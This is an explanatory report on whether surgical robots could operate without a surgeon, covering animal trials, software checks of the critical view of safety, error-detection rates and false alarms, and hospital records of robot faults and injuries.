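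| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon spent steering | 56 min | 32 min |
| From first dissection to critical view of safety | 16 min | 6 min |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Complications | None major | Some spilled bile and bleeding from the liver |

The surgeon controlled the bleeding with suction and heat, and neither operation had to be switched to ordinary keyhole or open surgery. The second operation was faster, possibly because of practice or because the animal was easier to operate on. Four members of the surgical team rated the system's readiness for patients at 2.5 out of 5 on average. They complained that the system's arms were weak and had a short reach, and that the system overheated and often had to stop for recalibration.

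Surgeons already use da Vinci robots to remove gallbladders in people, so the experiment adds little to the case for robots operating alone. It is more useful for showing what software would have to handle on such a machine. When commanded to trace a circle 8 cm across, the instrument tip strayed by about 10 mm, while established surgical robots are accurate to about 1 mm. A surgeon watching the camera picture constantly corrects such errors. Software would need to do the same and also deal with bleeding from the liver, which happened in one of the two animals.

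Claims that robots have operated without people continue to appear. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig without any human assistance* reported on a robot from the Chinese company MedBot, but the company's chief medical officer called the technology "a powerful tool to support surgeons". Such a headline does not establish who prepared the animal, who watched or who was ready to take over.

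### What survival in healthy animals can show

All four rabbits survived the week after surgery, and the team found no gross abnormality. The operations therefore caused no fatal bleeding or infection in that time, which tests on dead organs could not have shown. But the surgeon finished one operation, so only three of the survivors are evidence about the policy. Three survivors out of three are compatible with a death rate as high as 63%, compared with about 0.03% when surgeons operate on patients with simple appendicitis.

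Survival is also an imprecise measure of how well the robot operated. All four STAR pigs lived, and the two with weak joins gained weight during the week while the two with strong joins lost weight. The team found the weak joins only by removing the bowel and testing it. A rabbit that eats and moves normally after seven days could still have a small abscess or damage that would cause trouble later, and studies of human appendectomy usually count complications for 30 days.

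A healthy rabbit's appendix is clean and free to move, unlike the appendix in complicated human cases, about one in ten of which surgeons convert to open surgery. How much performance would fall in such patients is unknown, but there is some reason for worry because it has already fallen after smaller changes than the one from a healthy animal to a person with a burst appendix. STAR's first-attempt success dropped from 83% to 66% when it moved from artificial bowel to healthy pigs, and the rabbit team's phase predictor became useless with a new endoscope.

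Survival is even less informative for tubal sterilisation. An animal study would have to track fertility, or at least examine the tubes, to detect whether one was left open.

Larger animal trials alone could not close the gap in evidence, because measuring a rare complication could take thousands of rabbits and few ethics committees would approve such a trial. Saeidi and colleagues used only one comparison pig, partly for ethical reasons. A small trial could still test the robot much harder. Researchers could use animals with scar tissue or an inflamed appendix, make the robot identify the phases of the operation itself, and examine every animal's abdomen afterwards, even if the animal seemed well.

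## Tests of whether software can detect surgical errors

In the animal experiments, a person always watched for the robot's errors. A robot working alone would need software that could detect an error and act before it harmed the patient. How hard that is depends on what would reveal the error.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread structure | Taking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct | A second look at the anatomy before clipping, or an X-ray of the ducts |
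| Wrong step | Cutting before all the clips are on | Comparison with the permitted order of steps |
| Badly executed movement | A needle slips out of the tissue | Camera images and records of instrument movement |
| Device fault | An arm does not reach the position the software commanded | The robot's own sensors |
| Bleeding | A torn artery | The camera, unless an organ hides the blood; later, falling blood pressure |
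| Harm invisible on camera | A heat injury to the bowel | Fever and pain days later |

### Judging the critical view of safety

Most bile duct injuries begin with a misread structure rather than a slip of the hand, according to research cited by Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) in *When accuracy hides risk*. The critical view of safety, which guards against this, has three criteria:

- two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder
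- the triangle between the gallbladder's duct, the main bile duct and the liver is clear of fat and fibrous tissue
- the lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver

Surgeons often believe they have reached the critical view of safety (CVS) when they haven't. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) covers 279 gallbladder removals at a hospital in Tel Aviv. Surgeons reported reaching the view in 92.5% of the operations, but experts who watched the videos found it in 74.2%. An independent check before the first clip would therefore be useful even when a surgeon is operating.

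Software for this check computes a probability for each criterion from camera images. It learns from videos that surgeons have labelled. SAGES, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, reports that nobody could compare the early programs because laboratories used inconsistent labels, often from non-experts. The society therefore organised a competition on a shared set of videos.

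*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three surgeons from a pool of 20 rated each video. All 20 had passed an exam that required at least 75% agreement with expert ratings, but their average confidence in their ratings of the test videos was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

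Thirteen teams trained programs on 700 of the videos, and the organisers tested them on the other 300. The main score was mean average precision, which reaches 100 if a program ranks every image that meets a criterion above every image that doesn't. The best program scored 69.1, ten points more than an existing program that the organisers retrained for comparison.

The comparison by Alapatt and colleagues is weak support for their claim that the leading programs are approaching expert-level capability. The programs beat a hypothetical expert who sides with the lone dissenter every time the three raters split, and a real surgeon would rarely do so badly. The organisers also excluded videos in which the surgeon abandoned the standard operation because it was unsafe, which are the cases a robot working alone would most need to recognise.

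### From a score to a decision

The competition scored only individual images, but a robot must decide whether to clip. Xiang and colleagues built a program that makes this decision. Every second, it combines the three probabilities into one score, and it confirms the view once the score has stayed above a threshold for three seconds.

The team used the 700 training videos to choose two thresholds. The standard one lets the software wrongly confirm the view in about 10% of videos that lack it. The stricter one is meant to also keep that rate below 10% within several groups, including disputed videos, in which one of the three raters accepted the view and the other two did not. The team finalized the software and the analysis plan before downloading the test labels, which makes the results more credible.

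| Result on the 300 test videos | Standard threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong confirmations, all videos without the view | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Wrong confirmations, disputed videos only | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Videos with the view that the program confirmed, and not too early | 22 of 62 | 6 of 62 |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

Nearly half of the program's confirmations were wrong with either threshold. The stricter threshold prevented most of the wrong confirmations, but with it the program failed to confirm nine out of ten satisfactory videos in time. The program judged images less accurately than the best competition entries, so more accurate software might perform better.

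Better software could also wrongly confirm more disputed videos. If developers keep the overall rate of wrong confirmations at 10%, a program that makes fewer of them on clear-cut videos must make more on disputed ones. By the team's formula, lowering the rate on clear-cut videos from 6% to 3% would raise it on disputed videos from 21% to 29%. Across 11 versions of the software, the more accurate ones tended to wrongly confirm more disputed videos, but the data were also compatible with no trend.

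The remedy is to set a separate limit for disputed videos. To show with 90% confidence that the rate of wrong confirmations on these videos is below 1%, researchers would need to test at least 230 of them and find none, but the training set had only 135 disputed videos.

### Software already in a hospital

The Tel Aviv hospital routinely analyses its recordings with commercial software from Theator. At least two of three experts saw the view in 207 of the 279 operations, and the software recognised it in 144 of those (69.6%). In the other 72 operations, the software correctly did not confirm the view in 62 (86.1%) and wrongly confirmed it in 10.

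Of the Tel Aviv software's 154 confirmations, 10 (6.5%) were wrong, a much smaller share than on the competition videos. Most of the difference arises because surgeons had reached the view in 74% of the Tel Aviv operations, compared with 21% of the competition's test videos. If the software made each type of error at the same rate on a set in which only 21% had the view, about 43% of its confirmations would be wrong. How reliable a confirmation is therefore depends on how well the robot dissects, which a test of the software alone cannot measure.

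The experts all agreed on 74.9% of the operations. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58. When the same expert judged a video twice, kappa was above 0.8. Each expert was thus fairly consistent, but they applied somewhat different standards, and software trained on majority votes learns a compromise between those standards.

Smaller tests have produced better results. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* lists two studies of 40 operations each. In one, the software agreed with surgeons every time. In the other, it recognised 97% of satisfactory views and never wrongly confirmed a view. The first study included only planned operations, whereas 83.5% of the Tel Aviv patients had more severe gallbladder disease.

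None of these tests measured injuries. Xiang and colleagues point out that no dataset for the critical view of safety records them, so a "wrong" confirmation means only that most of the experts would have disagreed with it.

### Marking safe and unsafe zones

Other programs colour the camera picture to show where cutting is safe. One in the same review marked 82% of the zone that experts considered safe, but only 48% of the area it marked was in that zone. A surgeon can treat such an outline as a rough guide, but a robot that cut anywhere inside the outline would often cut outside the zone experts considered safe.

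Software can instead mark areas where cutting is dangerous. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, used 73 videos to train a program that highlights an "alert zone" in the tissue around the main bile duct. With this approach, the serious error would be a gap in the marking, because a robot would treat unmarked tissue as safe to cut.

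*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies anatomy during gallbladder removal, found that most studies used old recordings or lacked testing on outside data, and that difficult operations were underrepresented. No controlled study has yet shown that such software reduces bile duct injuries.

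### Wrong steps and badly executed movements

Software looks for wrong steps by labeling what is happening as a surgical phase or a smaller gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and then checking whether that step may follow the previous one. This works only if the labels are right. SRT-H's labels usually were, but the rabbit robot's were not. A departure from the usual order may also be good surgery, such as when a surgeon goes back to clear more tissue before clipping.

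A badly executed movement is harder to detect than a wrong step because the fault may be slight. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a detector that examines two seconds of video at a time. It compares the images with written descriptions of gestures and typical errors, such as gripping a needle at the wrong angle. It also uses the position and speed of the instruments when the data include them.

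The tests used two datasets. From JIGSAWS, which contains bench exercises, they used 67 recordings of stitching and needle passing. SAR-RARP50 contains videos of stitching during real prostate operations, with 40 for training and 8 for testing. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | F1 score | Windows judged correctly |
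|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS, bench exercises | 0.760 | 71.7% |
| SAR-RARP50, real operations | 0.746 | 62.3% |

The F1 score makes the result for real operations look better than it is. If the team calculated both figures over the same windows, at least 55% of those windows must have contained an error. A program that raised the alarm in every window would then have an F1 score of at least 0.71. The bench result may also be inflated, because the test recordings came from surgeons whose other attempts were in the training data.

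The detector takes about 36 milliseconds to compute a result, fast enough for live use. But it starts a new two-second window only every 1.2 seconds, so an alarm may come more than a second after the error. That may be soon enough to correct a badly held needle, but it would be too late to stop scissors from cutting the wrong duct.

Human surgeons made all these errors. A learned policy may make errors that surgeons rarely make, such as repeating a failed movement indefinitely, and a detector trained on surgeons' errors might not recognise them.

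### Uncertainty, unfamiliar images and fixed limits

Developers can also monitor the policy itself, for example by training several copies and comparing the movements they compute from the same image. A large difference suggests that the policy is uncertain, and the robot can raise an alarm. Similar movements are weaker evidence of safety, since copies trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake.

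The SAGES competition tested a related ability, how closely a program's probabilities matched the experts' uncertainty. The score was the average squared gap between the two, and the best program scored 0.022, compared with 0.124 for the comparison program. The teams' rankings on this test and on accuracy had a correlation of only 0.38, so developers cannot assume that an accurate program's probabilities will also match experts' uncertainty. The test also measured uncertainty about what an image showed, while a robot has to estimate whether its next movement will cause harm.

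Another kind of monitor looks for unfamiliar images by reducing each image to a list of numbers and measuring how far they are from those for the training images. A new camera may increase this distance without creating any danger, but an extra duct a few millimetres wide may barely change it. Some warning of this kind is still needed, because programs can perform worse on some groups of videos than they do overall. In the competition, the organisers split the test videos by country, equipment and technique and scored each program on nearly its worst group. The best result was 59.1, ten points below the best overall score.

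Fixed limits on force and position are simpler. The controller stops an arm that pushes too hard or leaves a permitted space, whatever the policy commands. These limits still work in situations new to the policy, and engineers can test them by conventional methods. But they can't stop a robot from cutting the wrong duct if it cuts gently and stays inside the permitted space. The rabbit robot's conditions for applying electric current had the same weakness.

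Alapatt and colleagues cite recent programs that look for bleeding and burns in surgical video. These programs would miss a burn that leaves the bowel looking normal. The robot could record how long the current flowed and how close the instrument was to the bowel, so that staff knew which patients to watch more closely, but these records would not establish whether an injury had occurred.

### Why most alarms would be false

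Suppose a serious error occurs in 1 of 500 operations. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of the operations with an error (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of those without one (its specificity). In 10,000 operations:

- 20 have a serious error, of which the detector catches 19 and misses 1
- 9,980 have no serious error, and the detector raises a false alarm in 499 of them

That is about 26 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct. For one false alarm per true one, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

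A surgeon in the room can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the screen. If the robot worked alone and stopped at every alarm, the hospital would have to call a surgeon in about 1 of every 19 operations, nearly always because of a false alarm. The hospital would therefore need to keep a surgeon nearby, which would remove much of the reason for having the robot work alone.

The calculation also assumes one verdict per operation. A detector that checks every 1.2 seconds would make 3,000 checks in an hour-long operation, and a 5% false-alarm rate per check would produce 150 false alarms. For only 5% of operations to have a false alarm, the detector could give one in only about 1 of every 60,000 checks, assuming that the checks are independent. Consecutive checks use nearly the same picture, so false alarms would probably cluster, and the acceptable rate per check would be somewhat higher.

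Current software is far from these figures. A robot that refused to clip whenever the Tel Aviv software withheld confirmation would have stopped in 125 of the 279 operations, including 63 in which the experts thought the view was satisfactory. It would also have gone ahead in the 10 operations where the software was wrong to confirm.

### What the robot should do on an alarm

The safe response depends on what the robot is doing. Before placing the first clip, it can usually hold still. If its grasper is pinching a bleeding artery, it has to keep its grip, because letting go would restart the bleeding. If it is burning tissue, it should switch off the current at once but may have to keep the instrument in place. Developers would therefore need to define and test a safe response for every phase of the operation, including the middle of a cut.

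The robot also has to identify what has gone wrong. Trying again, as SRT-H did after a missed grasp, is reasonable for a harmless error but dangerous if the instrument is holding the wrong duct. *CARES* (2025) introduces a set of prostate operation videos with six categories of error and reports that existing detectors can recognise that an error has occurred but have difficulty distinguishing one type from another. Such an alarm is much less useful to a robot than to a surgeon, who can look for the cause.

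When the critical view of safety is missing, a surgeon can clear more tissue and check again. If that fails, the surgeon may remove only part of the gallbladder or open the abdomen. Dayan and colleagues regard such changes of plan as sound judgement. A robot that can perform only the standard operation cannot change plan this way and would have to wait for a surgeon.

Yang, Kang and colleagues propose that a robot used to treat blocked blood vessels remotely should pause when it detects a fault, and that local staff should learn how and when to intervene. This plan is sensible when a distant specialist supervises the robot. In an abdominal operation, the local staff would have to include a surgeon or someone nearly as skilled.

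### When the monitor and the policy fail together

A monitor adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the policy controlling the robot. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error in 1% of operations and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous errors. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous error goes undetected in 0.1% of operations. If the monitor instead misses 80% of this policy's dangerous errors, that rises to 0.8%, and the monitor adds little protection. A test on errors made by people could still have shown a miss rate of only 10%.

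Training the policy and the monitor on the same recordings makes them more likely to fail together. If no recording shows a second duct entering the gallbladder, the policy may treat that duct as ordinary tissue, and the monitor has no example from which to learn that this is wrong. Smoke or blood on a shared camera can also mislead both at once. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* that tampered images can mislead learned policies too.

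The results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that even a separate program may fail when a check is most needed. With the standard threshold, it wrongly confirmed 20.5% of disputed videos but 8.5% of clear-cut ones. The disputed videos looked good enough to convince one trained expert, so a policy would presumably also be most likely to go ahead in those cases.

A monitor that uses a different source of information would help more than another program analyzing the same camera image. During the operation, surgeons sometimes inject a dye and take an X-ray of the bile ducts, or use a fluorescent dye that makes the ducts glow under a special camera. Either method can reveal a duct that is hidden in the ordinary image, although the robot would still need software to interpret the new one. To measure how much protection a monitor gives, developers would have to run it on the policy's own errors,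 including those made on anatomy that was in neither system's training data, and count how many it missed.

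## The record of robots already used in hospitals

Hospitals have used surgical robots for more than 30 years, long enough to learn what goes wrong outside the laboratory. Most of this experience comes from teleoperated robots, whose records show how often equipment fails when a surgeon is there to deal with it. The rest comes from a few kinds of machine that mill bone, reshape the eye or destroy tissue by themselves after a clinician has approved a plan.

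### Faults in teleoperated robots

In the United States, device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve their products. The agency publishes these reports in its MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used software to search 2.9 million of its records and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about robots for keyhole surgery from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

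The table shows the main faults and how staff responded. Conversion here means finishing the operation without the robot, by keyhole or open surgery. Some reports describe more than one fault or response.

| Fault | Reports | Reports of injury | Restarted | Converted | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Electric arcs, or damage to an instrument's insulating cover | 1,111 | 193 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
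| Instrument moved without a command or failed to respond | 1,078 | 52 | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 53 | 145 | 94 |

The faults that most often injured patients were different from those that most often made surgeons stop using the robot. Electrical arcs and broken pieces caused many injuries, but the surgeon usually completed the operation with the robot. System errors and video problems appeared in only 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 59% of the conversions to surgery without the robot. Across all the reports, staff restarted the system in 334 cases, converted in 780 and postponed the operation in 270.

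Alemzadeh and colleagues also read the 86 death reports filed before 2013. The people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by staff, and gave no cause for almost a third. Malfunctions were much more common in the injury reports, 62% of which involved one.

The newest large analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons did an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. Its rates imply about 8,800 reported injuries and 490 reported deaths. The next table compares those rates with ones calculated from the older totals.

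| Reports per 100,000 operations | 2000–2013 | 2015 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 609 | 420 |
| Injuries | 80 | 55 |
| Deaths | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Conversions | 45 | 22 |
| Operations postponed or abandoned | 15 | 2.1 |

### Why these reports cannot give rates

The data in the second table cannot establish that robotic surgery became safer, although the table appears to show this. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often harm occurs, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, and a report does not establish that the device caused the harm. The database also does not record how many operations went well, so researchers must get that number elsewhere.

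Only about 2% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found were voluntary, though people often describe this as a voluntary system. Manufacturers and distributors, which have a legal duty to report, filed the rest. The count can still miss events, because a company can report only what it learns from hospitals.

Changes in reporting can also alter the count when the robots stay the same. In 2012 the manufacturer began reporting more broken instrument cables, and in 2013 press coverage drew attention to robotic surgery. Reports rose from an average of 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007 onwards, so most of the increase probably came from changes in reporting. The da Vinci SP operates through a single opening, and Hsieh and Huang found that reported injuries were 30 times as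 frequent with it as with the standard models. This comparison is also uncertain, because surgeons may use the SP for different operations or report its problems more often.

Records that cover every operation give a better idea of how often robots fail. *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (Pham, 2025) summarises an analysis of the manufacturer's own data on 1,835,192 da Vinci operations in 2022. The robot issued at least one fault alert in 2.45% of them. Staff abandoned 0.07% of the operations and converted 0.05% to another surgical method. The rate of abandoned operations, 70 per 100,000, is more than 30 times the rate in Hsieh and Huang's reports. The definitions may differ, for example in whether they include operations cancelled before the first cut, but a gap this large suggests that MAUDE misses most of these events.

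*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. The robot or its instruments malfunctioned in 1.0% of operations. Malfunctions led to conversion in 0.09% and injury in 0.01%. These figures are good evidence that da Vinci is reliable when a surgeon operates it.

### The same faults with no surgeon present

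The 0.01% injury rate applies only when a surgeon is present. For a robot working alone, the more relevant figure is how often equipment faults force the surgeon to finish or call off the operation. This happened in 0.12% of operations in the manufacturer's data, or about 1 in 830. At that rate, a robot that did all 250,000 appendectomies in the United States each year would fail to complete about 300 of them because of equipment faults alone.

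Some of those robots would fail before the first cut, when staff could wake the patient and postpone the operation. In the reports Alemzadeh and colleagues analyzed, staff found about a tenth of the malfunctions before surgery began. Appendectomy is also shorter than many da Vinci operations, so there is less time for something to break. But when surgeons perform simple appendectomies, only 0.03% of patients die. If a quarter of the stopped operations ended in death because nobody could finish them, the robot's faults would add another 0.03%.

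Losing video would be worse for an autonomous robot that steers by its camera than for a surgeon operating a robot, who can remove it and continue with ordinary instruments. After a restart, the autonomous robot's software would have to work out which steps it had already done. When part of an instrument breaks off, somebody has to notice that it is missing and search for it among the loops of bowel, a task that a robot trained only to remove an appendix would not have learned.

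Unintended movement by a robot can injure an organ before anyone reacts. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a $700,000 settlement in the United States after a da Vinci arm reportedly moved by itself during a gallbladder removal and tore the patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and the settlement does not establish which caused the injury. Having a surgeon at the console did not prevent the tear, but someone still has to be able to stop the bleeding after such an injury.

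Surgeons do not always respond well to faults. In one case that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, an electronic part failed and caused an error that a restart could not clear. The surgeon continued, moving the camera by hand, instead of converting to surgery without the robot. The operation became very long, gas escaped from the abdomen and the patient was injured. Software that always followed a sound emergency plan might avoid such decisions, but it would still need a working machine to carry it out.

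### Bone-milling robots and the German lawsuits

Robodoc, which hollowed out the thigh bone for an artificial hip, is the most important early robot that cut tissue by itself. Caetano (2008) reports that its designers adapted it from an industrial robot and that German hospitals used it in about 10,000 operations between 1994 and 2004.

Before the operation, the surgeon used a scan to choose the implant and its position. During the operation, the surgeon exposed the bone, fixed the leg in place and matched the bone to the scan. The robot then milled a cavity of the planned shape while the surgeon watched.

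Robodoc offered a more exact fit than a surgeon could achieve with hand tools, but patients began to report nerve injuries, lasting pain and limping (Healio, 2005). The drill bits and the retractors that held the wound open had damaged muscle, and holding the leg rigidly for a long time had damaged nerves. By 2005, German hospitals had almost entirely stopped using robots in orthopaedic surgery.

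A group of patients also sued the manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, calling the robot "defective and dangerous", according to a news report quoted in KevinMD's *Nobody's safe* (2005). Another patient, who was left with nerve damage affecting her leg and foot, took her case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. According to ZWP online, the case concerned what her surgeon had told her about the risks of the new method, and the judgment in June 2006 was the court's first on computer-assisted surgery.

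Hospitals adopted Robodoc widely without first running prospective studies, so it is hard to say how much worse it was than surgeons with hand tools. The robot caused technical complications in nine of 97 hips operated on between 1997 and 2002 and followed for nearly four years. That figure has no comparison group and excludes 46 hips from the same series that did not have complete follow-up.

A surgeon watched these operations, but the harm still took years to appear in the medical literature. Damaged muscle may not look alarming during surgery, and the limp appears only when the patient tries to walk. Like bowel burns and badly placed sterilisation clips, such harm is found only if someone follows up with patients.

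Bone-milling robots later returned in newer forms such as TSolution One, which the FDA first cleared in 2015. Its software proposes a plan for each patient, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. As with Robodoc, the surgeon can finish with hand tools if the robot stops.

Reports on other orthopaedic robots again show mostly equipment faults. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) counted 546 events in MAUDE reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers 140 reports to the Australian regulator, including 46 for the ROSA robot and 45 for MAKO. Hospitals may use one of these two robots far more than the other, so the similar counts do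 not mean that they are equally safe. Both robots also mainly guide the surgeon's tools, so their records are little evidence about milling without a hand on the tool.

### Eye lasers, radiosurgery and water jets

In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) argue that medicine has already accepted autonomous machines without calling them autonomous. Their examples include radiosurgery, which destroys a target in the brain with radiation from outside the head, and lasers that correct eyesight. AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate, is a similar case.

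| Machine | What the clinician sets beforehand | What the machine does by itself | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye laser | The correction, and so the shape and depth of tissue to remove | Cuts a flap in the cornea and removes tissue beneath it | The eye surgeon |
| Radiosurgery | The target and the dose | Aims and delivers the radiation | The treatment team |
| Water jet | A map of the prostate tissue to remove | Moves the jet through the mapped area | The surgeon, using a camera and ultrasound |

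These machines make few decisions about treatment. An eye laser may follow small eye movements and pause if the eye moves too far, but it does not look for disease or change the treatment based on what it finds. A radiosurgery machine can correct for small shifts of the head, but clinicians choose the target and dose beforehand.

All three treatments have good enough outcomes to be in regular use. Eye lasers commonly cause dry eyes or glare, but lasting loss of sight is rare. Radiosurgery avoids opening the skull, but the radiation can damage healthy brain tissue, sometimes months later, so doctors judge the result from later scans. The water jet uses no heat, so it does not seal the blood vessels it cuts. Bleeding is its best-known danger, and the surgeon has to control it after the machine has finished.

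The consequences of stopping also differ. A radiosurgery machine that detects a fault can switch off the beam, and the team can often finish the treatment later. An eye surgeon can usually pause the laser without endangering the patient's life. AquaBeam is the most relevant comparison for an abdominal robot because stopping its jet leaves a bleeding wound. But a surgeon has to stop that bleeding, so AquaBeam's record gives little support for removing the surgeon.

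Gumbs and colleagues describe heart pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as fully autonomous "in all but name". These devices sense the heartbeat and determine when to deliver electricity, for years, with no clinician watching. They are a fair counterexample to the view that machines should never treat patients unsupervised. But a pacemaker mainly processes one kind of signal and has a few possible responses, which engineers can test thoroughly, whereas a robot removing an appendix has to interpret a changing picture and make cuts that it cannot undo.

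### Why fixed targets are easier than bowel

A robot can follow a plan made before the operation only if the target still has the shape and position the plan assumes. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so once the surgeon has matched a few points on its surface to the scan, the software can calculate where every other point lies. A clamp keeps the bone still, or sensors track it as one solid piece. Radiosurgery on the brain can also follow a plan made in advance, because the skull holds the brain nearly still and a frame or mask can hold the skull.

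Bowel has no such reference points. It contracts on its own, moves with each breath and shifts when the surgeon tilts the table or fills the abdomen with gas. Pulling on one loop moves the loops beside it, and cutting a band of scar tissue can release several at once. A scan taken on the morning of surgery may show that the appendix is inflamed, but not where it will be during the operation. The robot has to keep remapping the area from the camera image, which shows only the surfaces facing the camera. STAR could rely on a plan for longer because people had hung the bowel in position and attached markers to it.

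The prostate is soft like the bowel, but it lies deep in the pelvis and moves much less. The ultrasound picture shows the inside of the organ, whereas a keyhole camera cannot show a duct hidden by fat. AquaBeam removes a volume of tissue inside a boundary, so it does not have to find and close a particular artery.

Robodoc's history shows that an operation on a rigid target can still be unsafe. Surgeons could plan the cuts in the bone and hold it still, but much of the harm was to the muscle and nerves around it. Keeping the leg rigid made the milling more accurate but also injured some patients. Caetano cites Ludwig Zichner, who had long headed Germany's largest orthopaedic department, as saying that the trouble lay in applying one standard to people whose bodies differ. In the abdomen, nearly everything a robot touches is soft tissue, like the muscle and nerves that Robodoc's plan did not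 protect.

### Why reviews grade the same machine differently

Gumbs and colleagues put bone-milling robots at level 4 of autonomy, whereas Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3. Both describe a robot that mills bone by itself while a surgeon watches, following a plan the surgeon has approved. Gumbs and colleagues emphasise that the robot makes the cut, while Lee and colleagues emphasise that the surgeon chooses what it will cut.

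Level 3 is the better fit on the 2017 scale, which reserves level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. Gumbs and colleagues themselves call this autonomy programmed rather than learned. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon controls them directly and continuously. Lee and colleagues object that this description no longer fits a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

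An unsupervised appendectomy would require a robot to recognise the anatomy, choose its movements and handle complications, none of which a bone mill does. Classifying bone mills and eye lasers as level 4 could therefore mislead a hospital or regulator into thinking that such an operation is only one step away. Gumbs and colleagues do not propose taking that step, and want the surgeon to keep final authority.

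### Injuries reported with AI-assisted navigation

Software can contribute to an injury even when it doesn't move the instruments. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, February 2026) examines reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a route between two points the surgeon chooses.

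The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid leaked from around one patient's brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after an artery was injured.

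The new software is associated with more reports, but this does not show that it caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used TruDi more often after 2021, and publicity or lawsuits may have prompted more reports. To establish a cause, investigators would need to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its true position at the time of each injury, then find out whether any error came from the machine learning or from the older tracking equipment.

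Both stroke patients sued in Texas, and Acclarent denied their allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and the cases were still open when it published its report.

Recalls are stronger evidence of defects, because a company or regulator has decided that a product needs correcting. Reuters cites research that linked 60 AI-enabled medical devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale often misses problems that appear soon after hospitals start using a device. However, the research covered many kinds of device, and a recall does not show that the AI was at fault or that anyone was hurt.

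The TruDi allegations, if true, would matter for supervised robots as well as unsupervised ones. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A robot steering by the same wrong position would keep going, and a surgeon supervising it from the same screen might not know to stop it.

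## Keeping the robot and the operating field sterile

Hospital staff keep bacteria out of a wound in two ways. They sterilise everything that enters the body, and they put sterile covers, called drapes, over equipment that stays outside but comes close to the wound. On a typical robot for keyhole surgery, the parts divide like this:

| Part | Protection |
|---|---|
| Trocars and instruments | Steriliser, usually steam |
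| Camera that enters the abdomen | Steriliser, often a low-temperature one |
| Arms and motors above the patient | Sterile plastic drape |
| Adapter that passes the motors' movement through the drape | Arrives sterile, usually as part of the drape |
| Console and computers | Ordinary cleaning, because they stay away from the wound |

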